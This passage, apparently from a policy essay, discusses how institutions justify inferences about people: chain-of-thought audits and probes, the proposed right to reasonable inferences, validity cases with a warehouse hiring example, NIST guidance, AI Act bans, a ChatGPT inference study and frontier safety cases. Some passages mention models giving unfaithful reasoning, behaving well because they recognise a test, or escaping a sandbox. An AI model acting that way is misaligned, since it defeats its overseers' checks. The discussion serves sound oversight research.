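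The overseer could learn more by changing the postcode on the application and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. This uses the method of the hint test for an audit. If the recommendation changes, the postcode mattered, whatever reasons the model wrote. The overseer has to suspect the postcode first, though, and reading many chains of thought is an easy way to find inputs to test.

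*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks successful monitoring into a chain of five conditions, ending with a monitor that catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. These indicators would give overseers more information. If several show a problem, the earliest broken condition is where monitoring first failed.

### Looking inside the model

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not confirm that any chain of thought was faithful, because they had no separate way to see the model's internal reasoning. Tests of internal activity could in principle provide one. One common method is a probe, a simple classifier like those Bangera and Gupta trained to detect arithmetic mistakes. Young cites work that used probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that was missing from the written reasoning. Young thinks this approach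 might detect unfaithfulness that the text alone would not reveal.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activity without showing that the model used it. Finding the applicant's postcode there would prove little, since the model has read the form. To show that the postcode mattered, researchers would have to alter that part of the activity and see whether the refusal changed, much as Blank and colleagues did to trace a teacher model's preference. Changing the postcode on the form would be easier. Internal tests would be most valuable for influences that an overseer cannot easily edit, such as whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. So far, these tests can provide evidence about particular influences that researchers already know to look for, but not a full account of how a model reached its answer that could be used to check its stated reasons.

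## Proposals to require a justification for inferences

A private employer or lender can usually act on a forecast about someone without first showing that it justifies treating them worse. Germany's rule on credit scoring is one exception. Two proposals would make this justification a general requirement. Wachter and Mittelstadt would make it a right of the person concerned under European data protection law. Mukundan and colleagues would require institutions to set out the evidence for each important claim they make about people, and an assessor to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

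### The right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt's right covers "high-risk inferences" that organisations draw by analysing large amounts of data. An inference can be high-risk because it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, as when a shop works out that a customer is pregnant. It can also be high-risk because it is a prediction or opinion that nobody can verify but that is used to make an important decision, such as a forecast that a loan applicant will default.

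Either condition is enough in Wachter and Mittelstadt's full article, although they leave the threshold open to debate. Their earlier summary on an Oxford law blog joined the two conditions with "and", which would exclude the pregnancy inference because the customer can confirm or deny it.

An important decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects, a phrase taken from Article 22 of the GDPR. Unlike Article 22, the proposed right would apply no matter how much of the decision a person made. A lender could not avoid it by having a loan officer treat the score as one factor among several, or by buying the score from another company.

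Before using a high-risk inference widely, the controller would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. why the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

A company could pass the third test and fail the others. Suppose a lender tracks applicants' mouse movements on an online form and finds in a careful study that people who hesitate over the income box default twice as often. The method may be reliable. But applicants don't expect the lender to judge them by their mouse movements, and some hesitate because they have a disability or are reading in a second language. Wachter and Mittelstadt give mouse tracking as an example of an invasive and counterintuitive data source. They also mention advertisers who infer that people are addicted to gambling or alcohol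 in order to target them. The main objection in that case is to the purpose, and a more accurate inference would make the problem worse.

One proposal would apply a proportionality test to inferences that threaten privacy or reputation. The harm from using a source of data would have to be in proportion to the expected benefit, and the data controller should not make that assessment alone. The controller would also have to tell people what it intends to infer, how far it relies on proxies for sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, and whether it uses surprising connections, such as judging creditworthiness from clicks.

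These duties would start only when a controller deploys an inference "at scale". The lender could therefore study mouse movements before it had to justify using them. It would need that study anyway to find out whether the method was reliable.

Article 5 of the GDPR already requires fairness and relevance, but Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that these requirements are enough. Controllers define their own purposes, often very broadly, and so largely decide what counts as relevant. EU regulators have linked fairness to what people can reasonably expect, but Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that a practice can become normal and still be unjustified.

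The second half of the right would let people contest the inference as well as the decision. If a company wrongly lists someone as a homeowner, that person could send proof and expect a correction. Someone judged likely to default on a loan could argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete, or that the method was unreliable, and could use the controller's justification to support the case.

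The controller would not have to change an inference because someone contests it. Wachter and Mittelstadt state that they want to preserve companies' freedom to evaluate people, and that contesting an inference gives a person a chance to persuade the company, with no guarantee of success. They expect companies to listen because accurate assessments benefit both sides. This expectation is optimistic, since a lender with many applicants loses little by wrongly refusing one of them.

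The proposal therefore relies mostly on the advance justification, which would be legally binding. Its effect would depend on the standard a justification had to meet. The blog summary calls for minimum thresholds for testing methods before and after deployment, but neither it nor the article sets any, and the article leaves much of the detail to each sector.

### Objections to the right

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt thought this definition covered nearly any data a company handles, including its predictions about customers. The EU's data protection supervisor had asked lawmakers to guarantee people's access and correction rights in the directive's articles, but they moved the point to a recital.

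This objection is weaker than it was in 2019. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an authority or court decides how much of a claimed trade secret the person may see, and regulators could handle justifications the same way. A lender can also explain why time in a job is relevant to default without publishing the weight it gives to each year.

The right also would not give people control over the model. Wachter and Mittelstadt compare a model to a system of measurement. A patient can correct the height in her medical file but cannot change the metric system.

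The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and the most direct published criticism of the proposal relies on a similar idea. Writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) argued in *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* that companies should be free to draw inferences that look unreasonable, as long as they respect people's rights and the law. They imagine a bank that adds customers' behaviour on social networks to its credit scores because research shows this makes the scores more accurate. In their view, the bank should be free to do so even if some customers find the inferences unreasonable or incorrect, though it might need customers' consent for the data.

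In almost the same example, Wachter and Mittelstadt say a lender should have to justify using Facebook profiles and networks of friends in loan decisions. The bank's research would help it with the third test, but it would still have to explain why it is acceptable to charge a customer more because of who her friends are. Discrimination law does not generally answer that question, although Snyder Caron and Gupta warn that social network data can contain proxies for legally protected characteristics.

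Snyder Caron and Gupta also object that "reasonable" looks like a subjective test. This is only partly true, since judges already decide whether an expert's method is reliable, and a statistician can measure a model's error rate. But no statistic can establish whether a bank should judge people by their friends. Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies, the people they assess and wider society to discuss such questions, sector by sector. They do not explain who would settle a lasting disagreement, which seems to me the most serious gap in the proposal.

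Snyder Caron and Gupta would instead give people a right to negotiate with a human after an automated decision, though they recognise that the human may be a "token" who approves whatever the system produces. Their right resembles the second half of Wachter and Mittelstadt's in that neither guarantees a different result, but under theirs the person would have no advance justification to argue from.

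Snyder Caron and Gupta, discussing a broader plan to check AI systems against human rights, point out that a very small firm cannot pay for compliance the way a multinational bank can, and that vague words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" add to the expense. They also accept that companies must follow the rules a society wants, and that unpopular systems bring costs too, including lost customers and lawsuits. If the right to a justification covered only high-risk inferences made at scale, it would spare many small firms the expense, though not a start-up that scores a million people.

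**Freedom of expression.** A newspaper might use a model to identify politicians with suspicious finances. The model's inferences would count as high-risk because they threaten reputations, and a duty to justify them before publication could obstruct legitimate reporting. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that courts would have to balance the right to reasonable inferences against free expression, but they do not say where the balance should lie. An exemption for journalism would be sensible.

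Wachter and Mittelstadt want the law to protect data mainly according to how organisations use it and what effect it has, because a model may infer someone's politics from ordinary purchases. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions whether AI inferences are a good reason to stop treating categories of data as central to privacy law. It points out that data protection law kept its categories despite fears of a "dossier society" in the 1970s and 1980s, and of mass surveillance in the 2000s. It also asks what standard of evidence AI inferences should meet. If a company cannot actually infer people's politics from their shopping, its claim that it can is a poor reason to rewrite the law. The two positions overlap, because Wachter and Mittelstadt would keep the source of the data as a secondary consideration and would also require the company to show that its inferences are reliable.

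### Three kinds of validity

Mukundan and colleagues would require institutions to show three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity:** the output means what the institution takes it to mean.
- **Internal validity:** the evidence supports the relationship that the institution claims, within the setting studied. Researchers usually use the term for causal claims, but the paper applies it to other inferences too.
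- **External validity:** the evidence also applies to the people, place, time and working practices where the institution will use the system.

Their main example is the hiring model that predicts how long employees will stay. Suppose a warehouse has records of 200 former recruits, half of whom came through a temporary work agency. The records show how many left within a year:

| | Night shift | Day shift | All |
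|---|---|---|---|
| Agency recruits | 45 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 46 of 100 |
| Direct recruits | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 14 of 100 |

A model whose only input is how people were recruited predicts a 46 per cent risk of leaving for agency applicants and 14 per cent for direct applicants. If the warehouse keeps hiring similar people and assigning shifts in the same way, these forecasts will be well calibrated. Managers treat a high risk as a sign of poor diligence, and the warehouse rejects an agency applicant for that reason.

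The claim about diligence lacks construct validity, because the model predicts only who will leave.

The managers' reading also lacks internal validity. Agency and direct recruits left at the same rate on each shift, 50 per cent at night and 10 per cent during the day. The overall difference arose because the warehouse put most agency recruits on nights. Recruitment route still helps to forecast who will leave, but in these records it is not evidence of how committed the recruits were.

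External validity is also doubtful because the records cover only people the warehouse hired. If the warehouse assigned night shifts more evenly, the forecasts would fail even for applicants who resemble past hires.

### The validity case

To use the model, the warehouse would have to write what Mukundan and colleagues call a validity case. It would state the exact claim, the people and period it covers, and its role in the decision. It would give the evidence for the claim, the other explanations the warehouse had considered, and the reasons for thinking the evidence applies to these applicants. It would also name who must answer challenges and who can suspend the system. A claim that managers make only in conversation, such as "low scorers are lazy", would need the same support as one in the software's manual.

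The company that sold the model would supply evidence about its abilities and limits, but the warehouse would have to justify using it there. An independent assessor should review the case if the consequences are severe, the assumptions are in dispute, or the institution has an incentive to approve its own work. The paper proposes that assessors choose an accuracy standard based on how serious the errors would be and whether anyone could reverse them, rather than setting a universal threshold. They would choose the standard before testing where they can.

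The assessor's finding determines what the institution may do:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it before anyone relies on it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is too weak | Gather more evidence, narrow the use, or wait |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions |

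Mukundan and colleagues derive a duty to justify inferences from *Puttaswamy* (2017), in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under that judgment, the state must show that an interference with privacy is proportionate to a legitimate aim. They argue that a benefit that depends on an inference should count only as far as the evidence supports the inference. For example, a city could not count reduced fraud as a benefit of screening out dishonest applicants unless its model had been shown to detect dishonesty. They would extend the duty to private services that seriously affect people's lives, through whichever laws apply to each service.

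The institution would bear the burden of proof, so an applicant would not have to prove that she is diligent, which could be as hard as proving how she felt in an interview.

Nobody has yet tested whether validity cases improve decisions, and the paper calls for such a test. According to the paper, a completed template proves nothing by itself, and reviewers need expertise, independence and access to the evidence.

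### The rejected applicant under both proposals

Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, the label "lacks diligence" would be high-risk both because it damages the applicant's reputation and because it is an unverifiable opinion behind an important decision. The warehouse would have had to justify it before using the model widely. Work history is probably an acceptable basis for hiring decisions, though the warehouse would have to disclose if agency work was a known proxy for ethnicity, for example. The warehouse's own tests would support a forecast of who will leave, but it has no evidence that the model measures diligence, so the label should fail the proposal's third test.

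The warehouse could drop the label and reject her on the ground that she is likely to leave. This claim is relevant to hiring, and the figures support it. She could reply that recruits from the agency left because of the night shifts and that she has applied for the day shift. Based on the warehouse's own records, her risk of leaving would then be about 10 per cent. The warehouse would have to hear her argument, but it could keep the 46 per cent figure and the rejection.

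Mukundan and colleagues' assessor would first order the warehouse to withdraw the label, including from managers' guidance and the reasons it gives to applicants. The assessor would then separately examine the claim behind automatic rejection, that turning away people with high scores improves recruitment. An accurate forecast does not establish this. Day-shift applicants from the agency would be no more likely to leave than the people hired instead, and the warehouse might keep more staff by changing the shifts. The warehouse could not reject people automatically on the score until it had better evidence.

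Under the validity case, whoever reviews the applicant's reply would also have to be able to set aside the score and correct the decision. If the system was at fault, the warehouse would have to look again at similar rejections. I think this is the main advantage of the validity case over the right to reasonable inferences. The weakness of the validity case is that a legislator or regulator would have to create the assessor and the powers, and then pay for them.

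### Voluntary guidance from NIST

Much of this already appears in US government guidance. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the accompanying Playbook, NIST distinguishes the same three kinds of validity and warns about proxies for things that developers cannot measure directly, such as "hireability" and honesty. Developers should show that such a proxy measures what they claim it measures.

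The Playbook also recommends writing down the assumptions behind a measurement, defining the conditions under which a system is valid, and consulting people who know the setting. When someone tries to use the system outside those conditions, the organisation should log the inputs and may alert users or ask a human to review the result.

If the warehouse followed this advice carefully, it would probably discover that its score did not measure diligence. But the guidance is voluntary, so the warehouse could ignore it, or find the problem and keep rejecting people anyway. Mukundan and colleagues build on the Playbook by tying the evidence to each claim and adding consequences when the evidence is inadequate.

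### Banning an inference outright

Legislators can also ban an inference in a particular setting, whatever evidence a company offers for it. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. As Mukundan and colleagues explain, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces or voices, and Recital 44 refers to the scientific limitations of these systems. Other parts of Article 5 ban the use of biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. They also ban predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime.

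A ban spares people the work of challenging each inference. An employee does not have to prove that software mistook her nervousness for anger, and no regulator has to decide whether 60 per cent accuracy is enough. A ban also does not rely on companies to assess their own products. It is therefore attractive when the science is weak and people have little power to refuse, which is usually true of pupils and employees.

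But a ban covers only the inferences that legislators have named. Article 5(1)(f) does not apply to an employer that guesses from the wording of emails that someone is unhappy, because the employer is not using biometric data. It does not stop the warehouse from calling an applicant lazy because of her work history either. A ban also continues to apply if the technology improves, unless legislators change it. That is an advantage if the objection is that employers should not monitor feelings at all, but a duty to justify the inference would adapt more easily if the objection is inaccuracy.

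Existing law may already forbid some inferences without listing them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a borrower who gives her name and address for a loan, from which an AI agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. India's data protection law generally limits processing to purposes the person has agreed to or the law permits. The paper argues that inference is a form of processing, and that servicing a loan does not obviously include working out the borrower's sex. On this view, the inference is unlawful even if it is correct and the lender never discriminates. India's data protection board has not yet ruled on this argument. If it succeeded, it would protect people from unrequested inferences about protected characteristics, but it would do less about forecasts of default, which are plainly part of deciding on a loan.

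### Which inferences ChatGPT users accepted

People's reactions offer some evidence about which inferences are acceptable. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows people what a language model could infer from their ChatGPT history. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. Each participant chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the tool added others that it had scored as especially sensitive.

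Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.74. Inferences they found intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17. Participants often worried about how the system could have worked something out from what they had typed.

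Participants rated 166 of the inferences, or 77 per cent, as accurate, but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and did not want it to remember anything about family. Another was uneasy about a correct inference concerning gender identity and legal records. The tool also made mistakes, such as treating a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the person who pasted it.

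People's comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. The average was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' apps used it to act on the person's behalf.

These results support Wachter and Mittelstadt's decision to treat acceptability separately from reliability, since people objected to some inferences they considered correct. They also suggest that a justification for one use should not automatically cover another. But the sample was small and unusually familiar with AI, and no participant stood to lose a job or a loan. Monteiro and colleagues' tool generated the inferences, so the study does not establish what ChatGPT itself infers. Even a much larger survey would measure only what people accept, which Wachter and Mittelstadt would not treat as a justification.

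### Safety cases for frontier models

AI developers have begun to discuss a similar duty for frontier models, their most advanced systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI defines as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

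A safety case might support the claim that a model will not break out of its sandbox, the closed computer system in which it is being trained. The evidence could include tests of the sandbox, attempts to tempt the model to escape, and records of its behaviour. Like a validity case, a safety case has to connect the evidence to a specific claim, not just list completed tests.

The three kinds of validity also apply here. A test may measure whether the model can escape from one sandbox when the claim is about whether it would try to escape from any sandbox. The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. A result from early in training may not hold once the model is more capable. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) raises similar questions about AI evaluations in general, such as whether success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is good evidence of reasoning.

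OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models develop unexpected complexity at each new level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes different protections for each stage of a model's life. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them. Evidence from one stage may therefore not be enough for the next.

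A safety case concerns how a system behaves, while the right to reasonable inferences and the validity case concern what an institution claims about a person. Even if a model stays in its sandbox, follows its instructions and never deceives its developers, the warehouse could use it to call an applicant lazy because she once worked nights.
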